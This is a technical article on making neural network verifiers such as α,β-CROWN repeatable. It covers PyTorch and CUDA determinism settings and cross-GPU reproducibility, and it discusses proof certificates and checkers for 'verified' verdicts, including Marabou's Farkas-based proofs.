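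Exact repetition would also help in an audit. Suppose a reviewer finds that the verifier accepted a false property because of one invalid bound. If the bound appears only once in a thousand runs, engineers may struggle to find its cause. The FAA's researchers quote a definition from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that describes the advantage of deterministic code: "If it fails, it will always fail." The report doesn't discuss neural networks, so these arguments for verifiers are inferences from the general case.

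Companies objected mainly that they couldn't prove determinism. Their tools run on networked computers under operating systems such as Windows, whose internal timing the companies don't control. Some told the researchers they didn't know how to demonstrate determinism, and the report concludes that the requirement doesn't appear realistically testable. One vendor's tool sorts the parts of every model by name before processing them, so the order in which the user adds them has no effect. The vendor's evidence that this works was experience with more than 6,000 models, which it admitted had tested the property "only implicitly".

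A GPU makes such a demonstration even harder. The researchers suggest identifying and verifying any operating system routines that a tool uses. For α,β-CROWN, the equivalent list would include the GPU driver and NVIDIA's matrix libraries, whose inner workings the developer can't inspect. Repeated runs can't replace that verification, because matching verdicts don't rule out a rare change.

The survey behind the report was small, with 28 responses at a conference and 14 more from a mailing to over 700 people, mostly from companies making avionics and engine controls. It shows that the companies had these objections but doesn't establish how many developers shared them. The researchers also found that most applicants don't usually bring up determinism during qualification, so practice may have been looser than the written rule.

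The alternative is to let the output vary but check that each result is right. The FAA's 2003 order supports this for tools that don't affect the executable. In a NASA-commissioned study between 2014 and 2016, the avionics company Rockwell Collins and researchers from the University of Iowa explored a more radical version. The team worked through a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2. Wagner and Cofer write in the final report that the team also examined whether a developer could have the model checker produce a certificate for each proof and qualify only the program that checks the certificates.

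Under that arrangement, the model checker could return a different proof on every run. Only the proof checker would have to be deterministic, and it is a much simpler program that can run without a GPU. The study assessed feasibility and didn't obtain an authority's approval for a real aircraft, so it doesn't show that regulators would accept the approach for a neural network verifier.

For certification credit, the case for requiring correct, checkable verdicts is stronger than the case for requiring identical bits. The strict reading, which requires identical bits, protects the airborne software, and a verifier's bounds aren't part of that software. But if the bounds may vary, the developer must still show that each "verified" result is true, which is harder than showing that the bits match, and α,β-CROWN's ordinary rounding doesn't guarantee it.

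## Running the verifier deterministically

α,β-CROWN's deterministic option is off by default, and MathWorks gives slower performance as its price. The GenBaB configuration that zhouxingshi published doesn't set it, so anyone who reruns that benchmark from the same file gets the default.

auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the verifier's bounds, has a setting with the same name. auto_LiRPA's documentation explains that it makes PyTorch use deterministic algorithms, and α,β-CROWN's option presumably does the same. Neither description mentions the other settings that affect whether a run repeats, such as how the libraries choose algorithms and which number format they use. A user who needs repeatable runs should therefore set them explicitly, even if the verifier already sets some of them itself.

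### The settings in PyTorch and CUDA

| Setting | Cause of variation it removes |
| --- | --- |
| torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True) | Atomic additions and other unordered steps in PyTorch's own operations |
| CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8 | Matrix products that depend on which scratch memory the library gets |
| torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False | Choosing a convolution algorithm by timing |
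| Seeds for PyTorch, Python and NumPy | Random starting points |
| PYTHONHASHSEED=1 | The order in which Python goes through some collections |
| TF32 switched off | None between identical runs, but it avoids much larger rounding errors |

The setting in the first row switches many operations to a deterministic version, including convolutions, transposed convolutions and index_add, which a verifier probably needs. If an operation has no deterministic version, the program stops with an error. PyTorch's list of such operations includes cumulative sums of floating-point numbers and the gradients of several pooling layers.

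If an error interrupts a verification run, the run produces no verdict. An engineer can sometimes replace the operation that caused the error. For example, average pooling can be written as a convolution with equal weights, and convolutions have a deterministic version. The replacement computes the same function in exact arithmetic, but it may round differently from the layer in the deployed network.

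PyTorch can also issue a warning instead of an error and continue with the nondeterministic operation. verl, a library for training language models, uses this setting in its full determinism mode, described in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, so that mode can still run nondeterministic operations. Anyone who uses this setting in a verifier has to search the log for warnings afterwards, because nothing computed after a warning is guaranteed to be reproducible.

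PyTorch's documentation is inconsistent about index_add. The list above says that the operation becomes deterministic, but an example in *Reproducibility* (2026) shows it stopping with an error. The example is probably out of date, because Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed a deterministic version in 2024. Running the example's one line of code shows how the installed version behaves.

The setting doesn't detect every source of nondeterminism. If an operation writes several values to the same memory location because its arrays overlap, the order of the writes can still vary. The setting presumably doesn't cover kernels from outside PyTorch either.

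#### Matrix products

cuBLAS stores partial results in scratch memory called a workspace. When a program sends work to the GPU through several queues at once, cuBLAS may get a different workspace on each run and compute the product differently. The value :4096:8 reserves eight buffers of 4,096 kibibytes, or 32 mebibytes in total. PyTorch also accepts :16:8, which reserves far less memory but can slow down some products. The two values may lead to different methods, so the log should record which one the run used.

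If deterministic mode is on and neither value is set, some matrix products stop with an error. A user on PyTorch's forum got this error with an ordinary linear layer (*Why is torch.mm non deterministic?*). The variable has to be set before the program starts, so someone who calls α,β-CROWN from MATLAB would have to set it before MATLAB launches its Python interpreter.

#### Convolutions

Switching off cuDNN's "benchmark" setting makes the library choose the same algorithm on every run, but that algorithm may itself be nondeterministic. Turning on either PyTorch's general deterministic setting or the cuDNN-specific one rules out such algorithms.

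With benchmarking on, cuDNN repeats its timing test whenever a convolution has a new size. An image classifier that always receives batches of 64 may need only one test per layer. In branch and bound, the batch shrinks when few subproblems are open, and each new batch size can trigger another test. A second run of a verifier therefore has many more points at which cuDNN could select a different algorithm.

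#### Seeds and attention

PyTorch, Python and NumPy each have their own random number generator, and a program may create others that need separate seeds. Python also changes the hashes of strings every time it starts. This can change the order in which a program goes through a set of layer names, for example, unless PYTHONHASHSEED is fixed before Python starts.

Networks with attention, such as the vision transformers in the ship query, may need another check because PyTorch's combined attention operation has four implementations, three of which have nondeterministic backward passes by default. The attack at the start of a run uses backward passes to calculate its gradients. In deterministic mode, PyTorch makes two of the three deterministic and disables the third. None of this applies if the network file stores attention as separate matrix products, because PyTorch then doesn't use the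 combined operation.

#### Number format

In TF32 mode, tensor cores multiply 32-bit numbers using only the first 10 bits after the leading one. This can introduce a relative error of almost 0.001 in each input, about 16,000 times the limit for ordinary 32-bit rounding. In an earlier example, a ReLU neuron's upper line had slope 0.7 and should reach 7 at z = 7. If a convolution read the slope in TF32, the line would reach only about 6.997.

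In version 2.6, PyTorch had TF32 off by default for matrix products but on for convolutions. `torch.set_float32_matmul_precision` controls only matrix products, so a user who sets it to "highest" could still get TF32 convolutions. MathWorks lists no option for TF32, so the user should check the verifier's source code and switch TF32 off if necessary. TF32 can make bounds wrong in the third decimal place even when the run is repeatable.

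#### Cost and limits

MathWorks doesn't say how much the deterministic option slows α,β-CROWN. The slowdown depends on how much time a run spends in the affected operations. On an H100, the deterministic version of index_add took about 12.6 times as long as the ordinary one. If index_add accounted for 1% of a run, switching versions would add almost 12% to the total time. A proof that previously took 950 seconds would then take about 1,060 and exceed a 1,000-second limit. Users of deterministic mode may therefore have to raise the time limit to keep the same verdicts.

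PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across releases, commits or platforms, or between CPU and GPU, even with the same seed. Engineers should keep the exact build, for example in a container image, because a development version can change between commits without a new release number.

### NVIDIA's three levels for sums

NVIDIA's CUB library lets a programmer choose how repeatable a sum should be. NVIDIA describes three levels:

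| Level | Method | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not_guaranteed | Atomic additions in a single kernel | No guarantee of identical results |
| run_to_run (default) | A fixed tree in two kernels | The same bits for the same input, launch settings and GPU |
| gpu_to_gpu | Separate sums for different ranges of size | The same bits on different GPUs |

The lowest level saves time mainly on short lists, where launching a second kernel takes a noticeable share of the runtime. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found little or no gain from atomic additions, but they timed lists of about four million numbers.

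The highest level uses a reproducible accumulator that sorts values into bins by their exponents. In decimal, for example, one bin might hold whole thousands, another whole units below a thousand, and a third thousandths. The number 5,432.1 would contribute 5,000 to the first bin, 432 to the second and 0.1 to the third. All the contributions to a bin are multiples of the same unit, so the computer can add them exactly, like integers, in any order. It then adds the bins together in a fixed order.

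For the numbers 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴, the two large numbers cancel in one bin and the two 1s add up to 2 in another, so the total is 2 in any order. The method can still lose accuracy when a number is too small for the lowest bin. More bins reduce this loss but require more computation. NVIDIA uses three by default and claims tighter error bounds for this method than for ordinary pairwise summation.

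On an H200 GPU, CUB's highest determinism level takes 20% to 30% longer for large problems. That slowdown seems reasonable for identical sums on different cards, but the setting is of limited use to a verifier. It applies only to reductions, though NVIDIA is planning to extend it to other parallel operations. α,β-CROWN could use it for the final sum of 3,072 absolute values in the ship query if someone wrote a kernel for it, but most of the verifier's additions happen inside matrix products, which the setting doesn't affect.

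### Deterministic runs on a CPU

A verifier can also run on a CPU, where PyTorch uses the oneDNN library for many operations. According to oneDNN's *Primitive Attributes*, most of the library's operations give identical bits when the hardware and software stay the same. Some, however, use atomic operations, which oneDNN replaces when its deterministic setting is turned on. The setting is off by default, and the documentation lists certification, debugging and validation among its purposes.

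The guarantee covers repeated runs on one platform, which is useful for an engineer who has to show that a tool is deterministic in a fixed environment. It doesn't ensure that the bounds are valid. According to oneDNN's documentation, the setting may slow down convolutions, matrix products and normalisation, especially on some GPUs. Giving up the GPU would slow a verifier down more.

### When the batch size changes

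If every operation in a verifier is run-to-run deterministic, a second run on the same machine forms the same batches and produces the same bits. Batch-invariant kernels, which produce the same bits for an item whatever else is in the batch, help only when something changes the batches.

Changing the batch size can change the bits of a computed bound, even with every deterministic setting on, because the GPU may divide up the sums differently. An auditor who recomputes the bound for just one subproblem from a batch of 1,000 may therefore get different bits. The same can happen when someone reduces the batch size from 1,000 to 200 to run the verifier on a card with less memory.

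If a property holds, batch invariance could also keep the search tree the same across batch sizes, because the batch size would change only the order of the search. Two laboratories could then use different batch sizes and still compare their results for every subproblem.

Thinking Machines Lab divides the work of making a language model batch-invariant into three parts: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. These operations contain sums, so their kernels have to add the numbers for each item in the same order at every batch size. PyTorch's operations on individual numbers, such as ReLU, are already batch-invariant.

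A programmer can make a matrix product batch-invariant by always using the same tile size and never splitting a sum between processors. This is slower when the batch is small, because many processors then sit idle. A verifier also needs batch-invariant convolutions, transposed convolutions and gradients, which a language model's forward pass doesn't use.

A verifier could keep the batch size constant in simpler ways. It could process one subproblem at a time, as verl's deterministic mode does with sequences in its reward model, but it would lose most of the benefit of a GPU. It could instead pad small batches to 1,000 entries with copies of existing subproblems. This wastes some computation at the start and end of a search, and it doesn't help on a card that can't hold 1,000 subproblems.

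Even with batch-invariant kernels, a subproblem's bound can depend on the rest of its batch if the verifier's own program links them. The option to maximise only the lowest bound in a batch does this, unlike the default, which maximises the sum of the bounds. Early stopping may also do it, because a subproblem could get more tuning steps if others in its batch are still improving. An engineer comparing bounds between batch sizes can avoid this second effect by setting the patience equal to the number of steps, as the GenBaB configuration does for its initial tuning.

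### Getting the same bits from different GPU models

The deterministic settings above don't make two different GPU models produce identical results. Replacing the GPU's libraries with operations that fix the order of every addition can do this. *Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) describes one such library, RepOps, which lets a client give the same computation to several providers with different hardware and compare their results bit for bit.

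The opposite approach leaves the GPU's arithmetic unchanged and reproduces it on other hardware. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) reproduce the matrix multiplication of NVIDIA's tensor cores on a CPU. They argue that fixing the computation in advance, as RepOps does, guarantees reproducibility but often makes the computation significantly slower. With their method, the original run keeps its full speed and only the auditor needs the slow CPU version.

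NVIDIA doesn't fully document how tensor cores add numbers, so Badash and colleagues inferred it from tests. To find out which products the circuit adds first, they gave one group of products large values that cancel and made all the other products tiny. They then set the group to zero and ran the multiplication again. If the two results matched bit for bit, the circuit must have added up the group separately before combining it with the rest. Otherwise, some of the tiny products would have been lost to rounding when added to the large ones.

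On Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, the tests showed the same groups of eight products that Cankaya describes. On the later Hopper GPUs, the circuit adds the running total and all 16 products in one step and keeps one more bit before it cuts off the rest.

The extra bit can greatly change a result. For example, the products 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 sum to exactly 0.002. To add them, the circuit lines up all four with the largest. An Ampere GPU then keeps only bits worth about 0.00195 or more, so it drops both small products and returns 0. A Hopper GPU also keeps the next bit, worth about 0.00098, so each small product contributes that amount and the result is about 0.00195.

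Badash and colleagues also use this sum as an example, but they report a result of 0 for an L40S and 0.0020 for an A100. By the rules they recovered, the A100 should also return 0, and a Hopper GPU should return 0.0020. They may have named the wrong card, or a library may have arranged the products differently.

Their simulator matched the hardware in all 100,000 multiplications of random 16 by 16 matrices. They also report that it matched in every test with 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The tests covered 16-bit and 8-bit inputs on three GPU generations.

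This is strong evidence for the circuit itself, but it doesn't yet let anyone reproduce a verification run. Badash and colleagues compared their simulator with small kernels they had written themselves, whereas α,β-CROWN calls NVIDIA's libraries. An auditor would also have to know how those libraries divide a long sum into pieces. The paper leaves convolutions, attention and complete models to future work.

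The tested formats aren't the ones a verifier normally uses either. With TF32 off, α,β-CROWN's 32-bit products run on the GPU's general-purpose processors, which round each operation in the standard way. An auditor still lacks the order of the additions, which *Hawkeye* doesn't recover from NVIDIA's libraries. Cankaya's CPU program did reproduce the order of every sum, but for the building blocks of a language model rather than for a verifier.

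Badash and colleagues mention a third approach, which rounds intermediate results so that small differences disappear. With four decimal places, for example, bounds of 0.01372841 and 0.01372838 both become 0.0137. Two nearly equal values on either side of a rounding boundary can still round differently, so the first machine has to store its rounding decisions for the second to follow, and these take a lot of space. One advantage for a verifier is that a valid lower bound always stays valid when rounded down.

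### A configuration for one repeatable run

The following settings are for single-GPU runs that use α,β-CROWN's own branch and bound. The MathWorks example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* matches the names in the verifier's configuration file to the MATLAB option names.

```
# In the shell, before Python starts
export CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8
export PYTHONHASHSEED=1

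# In a Python script that starts the verifier in the same process
import random, numpy, torch
random.seed(1)
numpy.random.seed(1)
torch.manual_seed(1)
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False
torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32 = False
torch.backends.cudnn.allow_tf32 = False

# In the verifier's configuration file
general:
  seed: 1
  deterministic: true
  complete_verifier: bab
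solver:
  batch_size: 64
```

The verifier may change some of these values after it starts, so the script should print them again at the end of the run. The batch size has to be fixed and small enough for each batch to fit into memory even when other programs are using the card.

Input splitting also has two delays, after which the verifier changes its bounding method or starts another attack. MathWorks' page gives both defaults as "108 seconds", but this is probably 10⁸ with the superscript lost, because the attack's batch size has the same default. A delay of 108 seconds would make the search depend on the machine's speed, whereas 10⁸ seconds is more than three years, so neither change would ever happen. Explicitly setting both delays to a very large number prevents the changes whichever default is correct.

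With these settings, both runs start with the same files, seeds and parameters. If every operation returns the same bits for the same input, the first bounds are identical, so the runs split the same neuron and form the same next batch. The same is true of every later batch, so the runs produce identical bounds, the same search tree and the same verdict, as long as nothing external affects the computation.

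Several things still can:

- The running time varies, so a limit in seconds can still change the verdict, unlike a limit on the number of subproblems.
- A different GPU model, driver or library version may change any of the results. NVIDIA gives a similar warning for its own deterministic training settings and adds that the number of GPUs matters too.
- CPU workers may finish in a different order, and an external solver such as Gurobi has its own seed and threads.
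- A kernel from outside PyTorch may use atomic additions without causing an error.
- A hardware fault may flip a bit in memory.

A user can test the configuration by running the query twice, once on an idle machine and once with other programs running, and comparing checksums of all bounds after each batch. If the checksums differ, the first mismatch identifies the batch where the runs diverged, which narrows the search for the responsible operation. Matching checksums support the guarantee only for that query, because a different network may use other operations.

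### A deterministic run repeats its errors

The main objection to relying on determinism is that a program with a fixed order of operations makes the same rounding error every time. In the earlier example of a false "verified" verdict, the network's constant was the sum of −2²⁴, −1, 2²⁴ and 0.5, which is exactly −0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the four numbers can give four different totals, depending on which of the 24 possible orders the computer uses:

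| Computed total | Number of orders | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | Wrongly verified |
| 0 | 10 | Not verified |
| −0.5 | 6 | Not verified |
| −1 | 6 | Not verified |

A deterministic verifier that adds from left to right gets 0.5 on every run, so even a thousand runs would all produce the same false proof. If atomic additions made all 24 orders equally likely, only one run in 12 would return "verified", and both runs would be wrong in only one pair out of 144. The variation would warn an engineer that something was wrong. A deterministic verifier that used one of the other 22 orders would never make this error, but the engineer couldn't tell the two deterministic verifiers apart by checking whether their results repeat.

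PyTorch's deterministic mode can make a programming error repeatable. If a program reads memory before writing to it, the result normally depends on whatever the memory last contained. Deterministic mode fills such memory with a known value by default, so the program gives the same wrong answer each time.

Leaving deterministic mode off is not a good way to check for invalid bounds. Most GPU kernels already add in a fixed order, so it would try only a few of the possible orders, and an invalid bound may stay positive in all of them. Engineers can test the bound under more conditions by, for example, repeating the query with another batch size, on another GPU model or in 64-bit arithmetic.

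Deterministic mode makes comparisons between batch sizes more informative. If a subproblem has a bound of 0.5 with a batch size of 64 and −0.5 with a batch size of 1,000, and each result repeats exactly, random variation can't explain the difference.

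## Recording a result so that it can be checked without repeating the search

A deterministic rerun repeats the whole search, including any mistake in it. A verifier could instead save the argument behind its verdict in a record called a certificate, which a smaller program could then check.

A "violated" verdict already comes with a counterexample, which takes one pass through the network to check. For the ship picture, the counterexample is a list of 3,072 numbers that takes up about 12 kilobytes in 32-bit format. A "verified" verdict is a claim about every input in the region, so no single input can prove it. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers currently give no evidence for this verdict, even though the tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and researchers have repeatedly found soundness bugs in them.

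Certificates for "verified" verdicts can be very long. SAT ReLU, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, turns logic formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into small ReLU networks. A counterexample exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. Recording such a choice takes at most 100 bits, but showing that none exists may mean ruling out a huge number of combinations. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that a method for always producing certificates whose length grows only polynomially with the problem would prove that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal. Whether they are equal is a major open problem, and they may well not be. In practice, a certificate's length depends on how many subproblems the verifier needed.

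### Replaying the search tree

In α,β-CROWN's search, the discarded subproblems are the leaves of the search tree, and together they make up the proof. A checkable record would contain, for each leaf, the splits that led to it, in order, and the α and β values that gave it a positive bound. It could leave out the branching scores, failed attempts, batches and search order. Ladner and colleagues don't describe such an export for α,β-CROWN, so this is a possible design rather than an existing feature.

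A separate program would check the record like this:

```
read the network, the property and the record
compute valid ranges [l, u] for all neurons
for each leaf, in any order:
    require 0 <= alpha <= 1 and beta >= 0
    bound = lowest value of the leaf's linear function
    require bound > 0
while more than one entry remains:
    merge two entries that differ only in the sign of their last split
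    if no two entries can merge: reject
require that the remaining entry has no splits
```

The program never chooses a neuron, tunes a slope or looks for a counterexample, so its work is known in advance. The machine's speed affects only how long that work takes.

The loop at the end checks that the leaves cover the whole input region. In the earlier constructed search with neurons A and B, the run that split B first needed 7 subproblems and ended with four leaves:

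| Leaf | Splits, in order | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | input of B ≥ 0, input of A ≥ 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | input of B ≥ 0, input of A < 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | input of B < 0, input of A ≥ 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | input of B < 0, input of A < 0 | 0.5 |

Leaves 1 and 2 merge into "input of B ≥ 0", leaves 3 and 4 merge into "input of B < 0", and these two merge into the whole region. If a bug had made the verifier lose leaf 3, leaf 4 would have nothing to merge with and the program would reject the record. Checking the bounds alone would miss this error because the bounds of the three remaining leaves are all positive.

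The run that split A first would save only two leaves, each with a bound of 0.5. The two records differ, but both pass the check and prove the property. Nondeterminism during the search therefore doesn't matter to someone who checks the record.

If the verifier cuts the input box instead of splitting neurons, the two parts have to meet exactly. Cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at one third might give a left part that ends at 0.3333333 and a right part that starts at 0.3333334, so neither part would contain the inputs in between. The record should store each cut as a single number that both parts use.

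### Evaluating a leaf without rounding errors

The checking program can use slower, safer arithmetic than the verifier because it evaluates each bound only once. It can use outward rounding or exact fractions, the latter because every floating-point number is an integer multiplied by a power of two. Exact fractions suit small networks better than deep ones because the numbers get longer with every layer, as the product of two 24-bit numbers can need 48 bits.

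The upper line around a ReLU has slope u/(u − l), which usually has no exact binary form. The program can avoid the division by accepting any recorded slope s with

s × (u − l) ≥ u,

and using the line s(z − l). For s ≥ 0, this line is at or above the ReLU at both ends of the range and therefore everywhere in between. In the earlier example with l = −3 and u = 7, the nearest 32-bit number to 0.7 is about 0.69999999. Multiplied by 10, it gives less than 7, so the program rejects it. The next 32-bit number, about 0.70000005, passes.

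The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + c illustrates the whole check. On the interval from −1 to 1, the earlier formula gives the bound c − |α₁ − α₂|. Suppose the record contains one leaf with no splits and α₁ = α₂ = 1/2.

1. Both slopes lie between 0 and 1, so both lower lines, x/2 and −x/2, are valid.
2. The coefficient of x is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. This is exact even in floating-point arithmetic.
3. The bound is c − 0 = c, which is also the true minimum of the network.
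4. If the network file stores c = 10⁻⁶ as a 32-bit number, its exact value is 8,796,093/2⁴³. This is positive, so the leaf passes.
5. The only leaf has no splits, so it covers the whole interval.

The other run in the earlier example had to split the first neuron. Its record has two leaves, and both also pass with a bound of c.

If the tuning had stopped at α₁ = 0.5000005 and α₂ = 0.5, the leaf would still pass, with a bound of about 0.0000005. Rounding both slopes to the nearest multiple of 1/256 would raise the bound to c. Rounding the slopes normally lowers the bound a little instead, but it never makes the bound invalid.

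### How much to store

Suppose a search ends with 10,000 leaves and the verifier saves 5,000 values for each as 32-bit numbers. That makes

10,000 × 5,000 × 4 bytes = 200 megabytes.

Nearly all of these values are slopes, because a leaf has one multiplier per split and may be only 15 or 20 splits deep.

The estimate leaves out the neuron ranges. Each bound relies on the ranges [l, u], so the program has to compute valid ranges itself or check recorded ones. Simple interval arithmetic gives valid ranges quickly, but they may be too loose for the leaves to pass. To get ranges as tight as the verifier's, the program needs the slopes that the verifier used to compute them. If the 5,000 unstable neurons are spread evenly over four layers, each neuron's range needs two slopes for every unstable neuron in earlier layers, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. This comes to 18.75 million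 slopes, or 75 megabytes. All the leaves can share one set of ranges, but if the verifier tunes the ranges separately for each leaf, these slopes alone take 10,000 times as much space, or 750 gigabytes.

| What the record contains | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
| The splits only | under 100 KB |
| Splits, multipliers, and slopes as 8-bit numbers | 50 MB |
| Splits, multipliers, and slopes as 32-bit numbers | 200 MB |
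| The same, plus one shared set of slopes for the ranges | 275 MB |
| The same, plus separate slopes for the ranges of each leaf | 750 GB |

Leaves can also share slopes, since any slope between 0 and 1 is valid in every leaf. If each group of 100 leaves shared one set, the slopes would take up about 2 megabytes instead of 200, though some bounds might drop below zero.

With the smallest record, the checking program has to tune the slopes and multipliers again for each leaf. Any values that give a positive bound are enough, even if they differ from the verifier's. A search with 10,000 leaves has 19,999 subproblems. With 50 tuning steps each, the default that MathWorks lists for branch and bound, the verifier evaluates about a million bounds, along with their gradients and the scores for choosing neurons. Tuning only the leaves takes about half as many bound evaluations. Replaying saved values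 takes 10,000, about one hundredth of the verifier's total, plus the work of computing the ranges once.

α,β-CROWN also uses techniques that such a record would have to cover. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it tightens its bounds with cutting planes and with a method called Clip-and-Verify. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that the real network always satisfies but that its straight-line approximation may violate. The checking program would need a proof that each inequality really holds. Clip-and-Verify removes parts of a subproblem that can't contain a counterexample and tightens the neurons' ranges, so the record would have to justify those steps too. The user could switch both techniques off to keep the record simple, but the search might then need more leaves.

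### When a leaf fails the stricter check

A leaf can pass in the verifier's ordinary arithmetic and fail when the program evaluates it with outward rounding. For example, if the verifier computed a bound of 0.0000005 and outward rounding lowers it by 0.000002, the program gets −0.0000015 and can't accept the leaf. This doesn't show that the property is false, and the other 9,999 leaves remain valid.

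The verifier can then work on the failed leaf alone. It can tune the parameters until the bound exceeds the possible rounding error, or split the leaf again and add the new leaves to the record. Switching from outward rounding to exact fractions may also be enough, because the exact bound may already be positive.

None of this helps if the property is false in that leaf. In the earlier example of a false proof, the verifier computed the constant c as 0.5, but its exact value is −0.5. The checking program would get a bound of −0.5 and reject the leaf. Evaluating the network exactly at x = 0 would also give −0.5, so x = 0 is a genuine counterexample.

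### Marabou's proofs

Tree replay for α,β-CROWN is only a design, but a similar method exists for Marabou, a verifier that combines case splits with linear programming on a CPU. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how Marabou builds its proof, which is also a tree, during the search. Marabou copies each split into the proof and keeps two vectors for each variable that record how it derived the variable's current upper and lower bounds.

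Each leaf contains a vector based on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear constraints. In Marabou's version, the network's linear steps are equations of the form A·V = 0, where V contains all the variables, and each variable has a lower and an upper limit. The query adds the assumption that the property fails. The vector assigns a multiplier to each equation. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives a single equation, c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0, which any counterexample would have to satisfy. The checker then computes the largest value the left side can reach within the limits, using the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each with a negative one. If this value is below zero, the equation can't hold and the leaf contains no counterexample.

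The two-neuron network needs only one equation. Let p and q be the outputs of its neurons, so that

F − p − q − c = 0.

A counterexample would have F ≤ 0, and ReLU outputs are never negative. The left side is therefore at most 0 − 0 − 0 − c = −c, which is negative if c is positive.

The multipliers in w have much the same role as α and β. A program can find them with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because a poor choice only makes the proof fail. Marabou's form also tolerates small errors in the multipliers. If a variable between −1 and 1 should have cancelled but rounding leaves it with a coefficient of 10⁻⁹, the largest possible value rises by 10⁻⁹. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses a stricter form in which the multipliers have to cancel every variable exactly. A vector straight from a floating-point solver could fail that test because of a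 rounding error in the last digit, so a program would first have to convert it into exact fractions that cancel every variable.

Marabou also derives tighter limits from the ReLU functions. For example, if a neuron's input is at most 7 and its output is at most 5, the input must also be at most 5. Each step is a lemma with its own vector, and the checker has to confirm every lemma it relies on.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, the checker walks through the tree and mainly computes linear combinations. It needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If rounding led Marabou to a false "verified" verdict, a leaf fails the check and the user gets a warning.

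### A checker with its own proof

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), Komendantskaya says the checker should be much simpler than the verifier and have strong guarantees that its code is correct. Marabou's original checker, written in C++, was much simpler than the verifier but lacked those guarantees. Komendantskaya mentions the precision of its floating-point calculations as one reason to doubt it.

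*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a new checker written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The checker uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic, and Imandra both runs it and contains the proof that it is correct. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

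The proof covers the checker's reasoning from the equations onwards. Another program has to turn the ONNX file into those equations, and if it drops a constant, the certificate proves a property of a different network. Because ONNX has no formal semantics, nobody can prove that this step is correct for every file. The property file is less of a problem now that version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and standard parsers. Previously, each tool's developers had to write their own parser.

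### Size, checking time and scale

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) measured the size of Marabou's proofs on six sets of queries and tested ways to shorten them. Proof size is the total number of vectors for leaves and lemmas. The table gives averages for four of the six sets, counting only queries that every version of the method solved.

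| Benchmark | ReLU neurons per network | Vectors, original | Vectors, shortened | Checking time, original | Checking time, shortened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| cersyve (control systems) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 2.6 s |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

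Checking a proof can take longer than the search that produced it. On the CORA queries, verification with the original method took 1,278 seconds on average, and checking the proof took longer. These times are for Marabou's own checker, and the Imandra checker is probably slower because it uses unlimited precision.

Each vector in a proof has one entry per equation. An ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons needs roughly 600 equations, because Marabou adds one for every ReLU. If the program stored every zero, at 8 bytes per entry, the average original proof would take about 1.45 gigabytes and the average shortened proof about 250 megabytes.

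Limited to 16 gigabytes and five hours per query, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Removing unused lemmas eliminated all the memory failures, although 29 queries then ran out of time. The number of properties verified rose from 82 to 107.

The method starts from the leaf's vector and identifies the limits that vector uses, which are upper limits for positive coefficients and lower limits for negative ones. The program keeps the lemmas that supplied those limits, does the same for their vectors, and deletes every lemma it never reaches.

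A further step removes lemmas that a leaf uses but does not need. In an example from Isac and colleagues, the largest possible value at a leaf is −2, and one lemma contributes −1. Without that lemma the value is −1, which is still below zero, so the proof still holds. On the six sets of queries, their methods that include this step removed 37% to 82% of the vectors on average.

This step moves the value closer to zero, but the distance from zero also protects the proof against rounding errors. The published pseudocode allows a removal that brings the value to exactly zero, although the proof needs a negative value. A program that shortens proofs for a strict checker should therefore keep the value a small margin below zero. Rounding may already have affected these tests. One ACAS Xu query either failed the proof check or ran out of memory, depending on the method, and Isac and colleagues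 suspect numerical instability.

These networks are very small compared with others in the competition. Isac and colleagues included every VNN-COMP benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scales reasonably, and their largest network has 1,750 neurons. VGGNet16, an image classifier in the 2026 competition, has 138 million parameters. The vision transformers in the ship query are much smaller, with about 70,000 parameters, but these proofs don't cover them because they use functions that are not piecewise linear.

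### Proposals without experiments

A verifier can sometimes prove a property of a smaller network and transfer the result to the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) splits the certificate for such a result into two proofs: one that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original, and one that the property holds for the smaller network.

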